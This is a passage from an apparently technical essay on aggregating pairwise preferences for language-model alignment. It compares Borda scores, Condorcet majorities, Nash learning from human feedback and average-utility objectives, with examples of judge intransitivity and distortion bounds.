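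Both judges are now old, and stronger judges tend to produce fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds fewer with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and reports an intransitivity rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o's labels on the Nectar dataset. But asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict made its pairwise rankings less transitive, even though they became more accurate.

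Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models once they averaged the verdicts over all instructions, but they did find smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 0.50, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus with probability 0.72 and GPT-4o beat it with probability 0.68. An exact tie would violate strong stochastic transitivity, but if GPT-4-Turbo were even slightly ahead of GPT-4o, the three probabilities would satisfy it.

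More recent models also violate strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, people in a moral dilemma, cities and isotopes, with 50 items in each category. In nearly every case, comparison with simulated choices showed that the average violation was too large to be explained by a single scale of value and an increasing link. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

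However, their measure doesn't show how often the score and the majority disagree. It sorts each set of three items by Borda score and checks whether the first beats the third by a large enough margin. For the 100 judges who ranked A, B and C, the sorted order is B, A, C. B beats C with probability 0.95, so the measure records no violation, even though most judges prefer A to B. The items also weren't responses to a prompt, although the jokes are similar.

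### Rankings of models

A model's win rate against a fixed baseline model is its score when that baseline supplies every opposing response. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in a given pair of rankings. Some of these changes may involve near-ties, but the choice of μ affected the published order.

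They also fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to a round-robin tournament and compared the results with human votes on Chatbot Arena. After correcting for answer length, the tournament ordered about 13 of the 190 pairs of models differently from the Arena, compared with about 17 for AlpacaEval's usual single baseline. The improvement probably comes from using more opponents rather than from the Bradley–Terry model, because Bradley–Terry ratings and average win rates give the same order in a balanced round robin, by the theorem on fitted rewards.

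Chatbot Arena's comparisons are far from balanced. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), its data covered 129 models in September 2024 but only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that the site uses Bradley–Terry ratings instead of average win rates because some models face stronger opponents than others. The two methods could therefore rank models differently solely because of which opponents each model faced.

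Ranking methods can also agree closely because of the kind of data they are given. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 methods to 20 models' answers on four mathematics benchmarks. The resulting rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy, where 1 means identical orders. On one benchmark, the Bradley–Terry ranking matched the accuracy ranking exactly. But each answer was either right or wrong. If a tie counts as half a win, a model with accuracy a has a win rate of 1/2 + (a − b)/2 against one with accuracy b. The score and the majority must then both rank the models by accuracy, so this agreement is weak evidence about preferences between open-ended responses.

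To find real disagreements on a leaderboard, we have to compare its ratings with majority votes. Elo uses the same logistic formula as Bradley–Terry, and *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson et al., 2025) shows that Elo can rank another agent above a Condorcet winner, as the fitted reward did for A, B and C.

### Separating real disagreement from noise and artefacts

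An apparent disagreement can reflect real differences between judges. Chawla and colleagues modelled human choices in the moral dilemmas as a mixture of consistent orderings and needed the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings. They suggest that a single language model can also behave like a mixture of judges. One ordering was enough to model Gemma 4 31B's choices for the moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes, but its choices for the jokes required about three.

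Sampling noise can produce cycles even when the true preferences have none. Suppose three responses have a consistent majority ordering and every majority is 55 to 45. With one vote per pair, the recorded majorities form a cycle 25% of the time. With 100 votes per pair, they still form one about 13% of the time. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs often dominate measures of a judge's inconsistency but matter least for recovering the ranking.

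*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' choices between films, accounts for noise by comparing the number of observed cycles with the number in simulated Bradley–Terry data with the same number of comparisons per pair. A similar simulation under strong stochastic transitivity would show how many disagreements between the score and the majority to expect from noise alone.

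The judge's procedure can create cycles too. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the two answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging both orders instead of choosing one at random reduced cycles by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained even when none of the verdicts depended on the order, so Xu and colleagues conclude that order is not the only cause. Chawla and colleagues also found significant violations when they held both the order and the wording of the question fixed.

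How a judge's output is turned into a verdict also affects how often transitivity is violated. With the same judge and prompt, the method in *TrustJudge* (2025) reduces the rate of transitivity violations in sets of five responses by 11 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model.

Presentation order may also affect the 73.8% figure. The algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues describe queries the preference model on each pair in only one order, then subtracts the result from 1 to get the reverse probability. If the model favours whichever response is presented first, this bias becomes part of the preference matrix.

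### What would a decisive measurement need?

The easiest improvement is to count how many of the existing 64-response samples have a Condorcet winner. This needs no new data and would split the 26.2% into its two parts. Querying each pair in both orders would show how much of the disagreement depends on presentation order.

Measuring human preferences would require a fixed set of responses for each prompt, drawn from a stated μ, and votes on every pair from the same population of judges, with the order of the two responses randomized. Eight responses make 28 pairs. Identifying a 55 to 45 majority reliably takes 270 votes per pair, so each prompt would need about 7,600 votes, and 100 prompts would need about 760,000. A study estimating only the overall rate of disagreement could collect fewer votes per pair and use simulations to correct for noise.

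Confirming that preferences are transitive takes even more data than spotting an apparent violation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) constructs a test that can provide positive evidence that there are no cycles. With three responses and a 55-to-45 majority in each pair, the test needs about 840 votes per pair for an 80% chance of confirming that there are no cycles. Toyoda leaves a corresponding test for strong stochastic transitivity to future work.

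Measuring the effect on quality would require applying both selection rules to the same preference matrix and comparing their choices only when a Condorcet winner exists. If the rules chose different responses on 26% of prompts, a one-point gap in win rate would be twice its standard error with about 3,100 prompts. Only about 800 of those would need judging, because both rules return the same response on the rest.

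## When the orderings differ, which one should be optimized?

The choice depends on the developer's goal. Optimizing the Borda score favours responses that do well against many alternatives, while following the majority favours responses that win head-to-head votes. Some researchers argue instead for maximizing the average benefit to users, which pairwise preferences measure only indirectly.

### The case for the score

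Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities. Among the 100 judges, 95 rank B first or second, while 45 rank A last. The survey also reports the usual complaint that such a rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some judges love and others hate. Duplicated responses and strategic voting are also known problems for Borda rules.

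A more basic objection is that the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective order of two alternatives to depend only on how each person orders those two. If every judge moved C to the bottom without reordering A and B, A would overtake B by 155 points to 145. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no rule that produces a collective ranking from every possible set of individual rankings can satisfy independence, respect unanimous preferences, and avoid having a dictator.

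*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) argues that Arrow's condition is too strict. The condition's usual purpose is to prevent spoilers. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, but Trump has the most first places because Rubio takes first places from Kasich. C is not a spoiler in this sense, since no judge ranks it first.

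Maskin argues that where people rank a third alternative can show how strongly they feel about the other two. Suppose an observer knows nothing that distinguishes x, y and z, so that swapping their names leaves the probability distribution of a person's utilities unchanged. If the person ranks z between x and y, x and y have the highest and lowest utilities. Otherwise, they are next to each other in the ranking. The expected gap between their utilities is therefore larger when z is between them. For three independent utilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected gap is 1/2 with z in between and 1/4 otherwise. By this reasoning, the 45 judges who rank C between B and A probably prefer B to A more strongly than the 50 who rank A just above B prefer A to B.

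Maskin therefore proposes modified independence. The collective order of x and y must stay the same if each person keeps them in the same order and keeps the same number of alternatives between them. This still rules out plurality voting and runoffs, which are vulnerable to spoilers. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence and six other conditions:

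- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- **Anonymity:** it treats all voters equally.
- **Neutrality:** it treats all alternatives equally.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if x and y are tied and some voters switch from y to x, x moves ahead.
- **Ranking consistency:** if separate groups all arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative is also the top one for the groups combined.
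- **Continuity:** if x ranks at least as high as y throughout a converging sequence of electorates, it also does so in the limit.

Almost every standard voting rule meets these six conditions, so modified independence distinguishes the Borda count from the others. Majority rule meets every condition except unrestricted domain, because it can produce cycles.

### Do Maskin's conditions hold for a chosen μ?

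The theorem assumes a finite set of alternatives, strict individual rankings and equal treatment of alternatives. It doesn't cover an arbitrary μ or a continuous space, but we can check each condition from the definition of the score. As with average verdicts, a judge who prefers y to y' adds to y's lead half the combined probability of y and y' under μ, plus the probability of the responses the judge ranks between them.

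| Condition | Finite set, μ with full support | Continuous space, continuous μ |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted domain** | Holds | Holds for measurable rankings |
| **Anonymity** | Holds | Holds |
| **Ranking consistency** | Holds | Holds |
| **Continuity** | Holds | Holds |
| **Positive responsiveness** | Holds | A tie may remain a tie |
| **Neutrality** | Holds only if μ is uniform | Holds only for relabellings that preserve μ |
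| **Modified independence** | Holds with probability in place of number | Holds with probability in place of number |

Positive responsiveness can fail in a continuous space because a judge may rank two responses so close together that μ has zero probability of sampling a response between them. Swapping the two then changes neither score. Modified independence needs rewording because a common response ranked between y and y' adds more to the gap between their scores than a rare one does.

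These checks show that the score has the adapted properties, but they don't show that it is the only rule with them. Maskin's uniqueness proof relies on neutrality, and he leaves open which rules satisfy the other conditions when both neutrality and anonymity are dropped. The argument about intensity is also weaker. If μ is a language model's output distribution, the probability of the responses ranked between two others partly reflects what the model tends to write rather than how strongly the judge prefers one of the two to the other.

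### The case for the majority

If A and B were the only candidates, 55 of the 100 judges would choose A, and A would have the higher score. Adding C puts B first under a uniform μ, even though no judge ranks C first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that an alignment method should resist such changes whenever possible and return a response that most people prefer to each alternative. This argument is especially strong if C is a candidate only because a model happened to generate it.

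One reply, based on Maskin's argument, is that C's position may indicate how strongly people feel about A and B. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical. If comparisons with third responses predict how much people care about A and B, ignoring them wastes information. If those comparisons mainly reflect which candidates were chosen, using them lets the sampler influence the result.

Following the majority also requires a policy for cycles. Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for the policy π that maximizes its lowest win rate against any other policy:

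max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π').

The solution is the equilibrium of the pairwise game that Hosseini and colleagues used to choose among sampled responses. Both players have the same options, so the equilibrium wins at least half the time against every opponent. Without a KL penalty, it is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

This is why the equilibrium policy always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one. Any policy that sometimes returned something else would win less than half the time against the Condorcet winner. For A, B and C, the equilibrium policy always returns A.

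If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium usually mixes several responses. In an example from Munos and colleagues, there are three responses and three types of people, and each type has a preference between only one pair of responses. The first type (31% of the population) prefers the second response to the first, the second type (34.5%) prefers the first to the third, and the third type (34.5%) prefers the third to the second. People choose at random on all other pairs. The majority preferences then form a cycle, and the equilibrium returns the first two responses 34.5% of the time each and the third 31% of the time.

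If every pair is compared equally often, a fitted Bradley–Terry reward gives the first response a slightly higher score than any other, so training without a penalty would always return it. If the first type grew to just over a third of the population, training would switch entirely to the second response, while the equilibrium would barely change. The equilibrium also doesn't depend on which μ supplied the comparisons, as long as the preference model is accurate for every pair.

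But equilibria can change just as abruptly when there is a Condorcet winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses that are almost tied. RLHF and NLHF both always return the one with slightly more support, so a tiny change in the votes can reverse the result. The objection therefore applies to both orderings.

A proportional policy would instead return each response as often as people rank it first. Kim and colleagues show that pairwise preferences don't contain enough information to do this. For example, the matrix for A, B and C could also come from 50 judges who rank A, B, C, 5 who rank B, A, C, 40 who rank B, C, A and 5 who rank C, A, B. C would then have five first places instead of none. Kim and colleagues infer which first-place shares are possible and choose a policy roughly proportional to them, with an option to favour the Condorcet winner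 more strongly.

Maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity, which the Borda count satisfies. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 0.6. The maximal lottery then picks each response a third of the time. If X's chance of beating Y rises to 0.7, X's share falls to a quarter and Z's rises to a half. Z gains because Y, the response that usually beats it, is now a weaker choice. A developer who wants improvements to a response to always count in its favour has a reason to prefer the Borda score.

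### The case for average reward

The score and the majority ordering both use preferences as a stand-in for how much people benefit. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which neither ordering matches the ordering by average benefit. Three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths, and each type's preferences follow a separate Bradley–Terry model.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
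|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward for users who want long summaries** | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Reward for users who want short summaries** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward for users who slightly prefer medium** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average reward** | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| **Score, uniform μ** | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Medium summaries have the highest score and beat each alternative with probability 0.503, but they have the lowest average reward. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". Someone who cares about equality might still choose medium summaries, because they are the only ones that give every type a positive reward.

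Shirali and colleagues defend the average on the grounds that comparisons reveal each type's rewards only up to an added constant. If we rank the summaries by their reward for the worst-off type, the medium summary comes first. Adding 5 to every reward for the first and third types changes none of their choices, but it moves the short summary to first place. With an average, adding a constant to one type's rewards raises every summary's average by the same amount, so the order doesn't change.

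They prove that, under mild conditions, if a rule combines only the types' rewards for a single response and its ordering is the same for all rewards consistent with the preferences, the rule must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Weighting each person equally then gives the average. The theorem doesn't rule out the Borda score, because a response's Borda score also depends on its opponents' rewards.

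Another argument for averaging comes from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses to justify its objective. If individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for choosing between lotteries, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

Maskin objects that utilities inferred from lotteries measure attitudes to risk, which may differ from the strength of a preference. Bradley–Terry rewards have a similar weakness because they measure how consistently people choose. Suppose two people would benefit equally from the better of two responses, but one chooses it 95% of the time and the other, who is less careful, chooses it 60% of the time. The estimated reward gap is 2.9 for the first person and 0.4 for the second.

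Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons alone, because different rewards can produce the same preference probabilities. For example, if everyone is indifferent between two responses, each wins half the time. Each also wins half the time if a quarter of people get 4 more units of reward from the first response than from the second and the rest get about 0.67 less. The first response's average reward is then 0.5 higher instead of equal.

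### How much average utility can be lost?

Even if a developer can't identify the best policy, there may be a limit on how far the chosen one falls short. Gölz and colleagues measure the shortfall by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the chosen policy's average utility, in the worst case over populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))). A larger β means more consistent choices. The bounds below are for unlimited data.

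With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. For β = 5, D is about 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best average utility. The proof uses a population in which a small minority benefits greatly from one response and everyone else slightly prefers the others. For β = 5, suppose 2.5% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value that response at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every response then wins about half its comparisons, but the minority's favourite has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other. The votes can't reveal this because the logistic function is steepest near zero, so a large difference in utility counts for less than its full size.

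Without a KL limit, the NLHF equilibrium has a worst-case distortion of exactly D, the best possible guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of D² for the Borda winner, or about 6.4 when β = 5. For large β, the Borda winner's worst-case distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the equilibrium's.

The equilibrium has the better bound because it wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Converting that win rate into utility introduces one factor of D. The Borda bound has two factors because its proof relies on comparing both the chosen response and the best one with random opponents. A developer who cares about average utility but has only anonymous comparisons therefore has a reason to choose the majority winner when there is a clear one.

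This guarantee applies to the worst possible population, so the score can still do better on a particular one. Brodkey and Tamez (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that it covers the population as a whole and not each group of users. A policy can meet the bound overall while serving one group badly.

The gap between the methods can be much larger when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy. NLHF's distortion is still bounded by D, but Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, no function of β bounds RLHF's distortion. The exponential cases depend on μ being very different from the reference policy, and they left open how RLHF behaves when the two match.

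*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, answers this question for RLHF with clipped rewards, which caps how large rewards can be. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under μ and under the reference policy. If one response is 1,000 times as likely under μ as under the reference policy, B must be at least 6.9. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. When μ equals the reference policy, the distortion is at most a constant times β, so RLHF matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor.

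The *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* summary concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This gives a developer who uses a fitted reward a reason to collect comparisons between responses from the reference policy. But doing so doesn't make the Borda ordering the same as the ordering by average utility, since even the best possible guarantee allows a large loss.

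### Two sets of utilities for A, B and C

Given the ballots for A, B and C, either A or B could have the higher average utility. Suppose every judge always chooses the response with the higher utility, and each judge's best response is worth 1 and worst is worth 0. The two populations below differ only in how much the 50 judges in the largest group value B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 judges, first population** | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
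| **50 judges, second population** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **5 judges, both populations** | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **45 judges, both populations** | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Average, first population** | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Average, second population** | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Both populations cast the same ballots and produce the same preference matrix. In both, the uniform score puts B first and the majority puts A first. Average utility is higher for A in the first population and for B in the second, so neither the matrix nor the full ballots can show which response people benefit from more.

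If the 50 judges value B at v, its average utility is 0.45 + 0.5v, which exceeds A's 0.55 when v is above 0.2. The Borda count is equivalent to assuming that every judge's second choice is worth 0.5. The averages are then 0.55, 0.70 and 0.25, the same as the uniform scores without self-comparisons.

B is also the safer choice in this example. It always has at least 82% of the best possible average utility, whereas A might have only 58%. So although the equilibrium has a better guarantee over all populations, its choice isn't better for every set of ballots. But B's advantage here depends on giving every judge the same range of utilities. If the 45 judges who rank B first cared only a tenth as much about the outcome, A would have the higher average for every possible v.

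More informative data could help a developer choose. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the types of annotator, under assumptions about how annotators' utilities depend on features of the responses. Response times could also help, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, under its model of choices and response times, a developer with enough data can find the option with the highest average utility, which reduces the distortion to 1. For A and B, response times would be useful if they showed whether the 50 judges find B almost as good as A or almost as bad as C.
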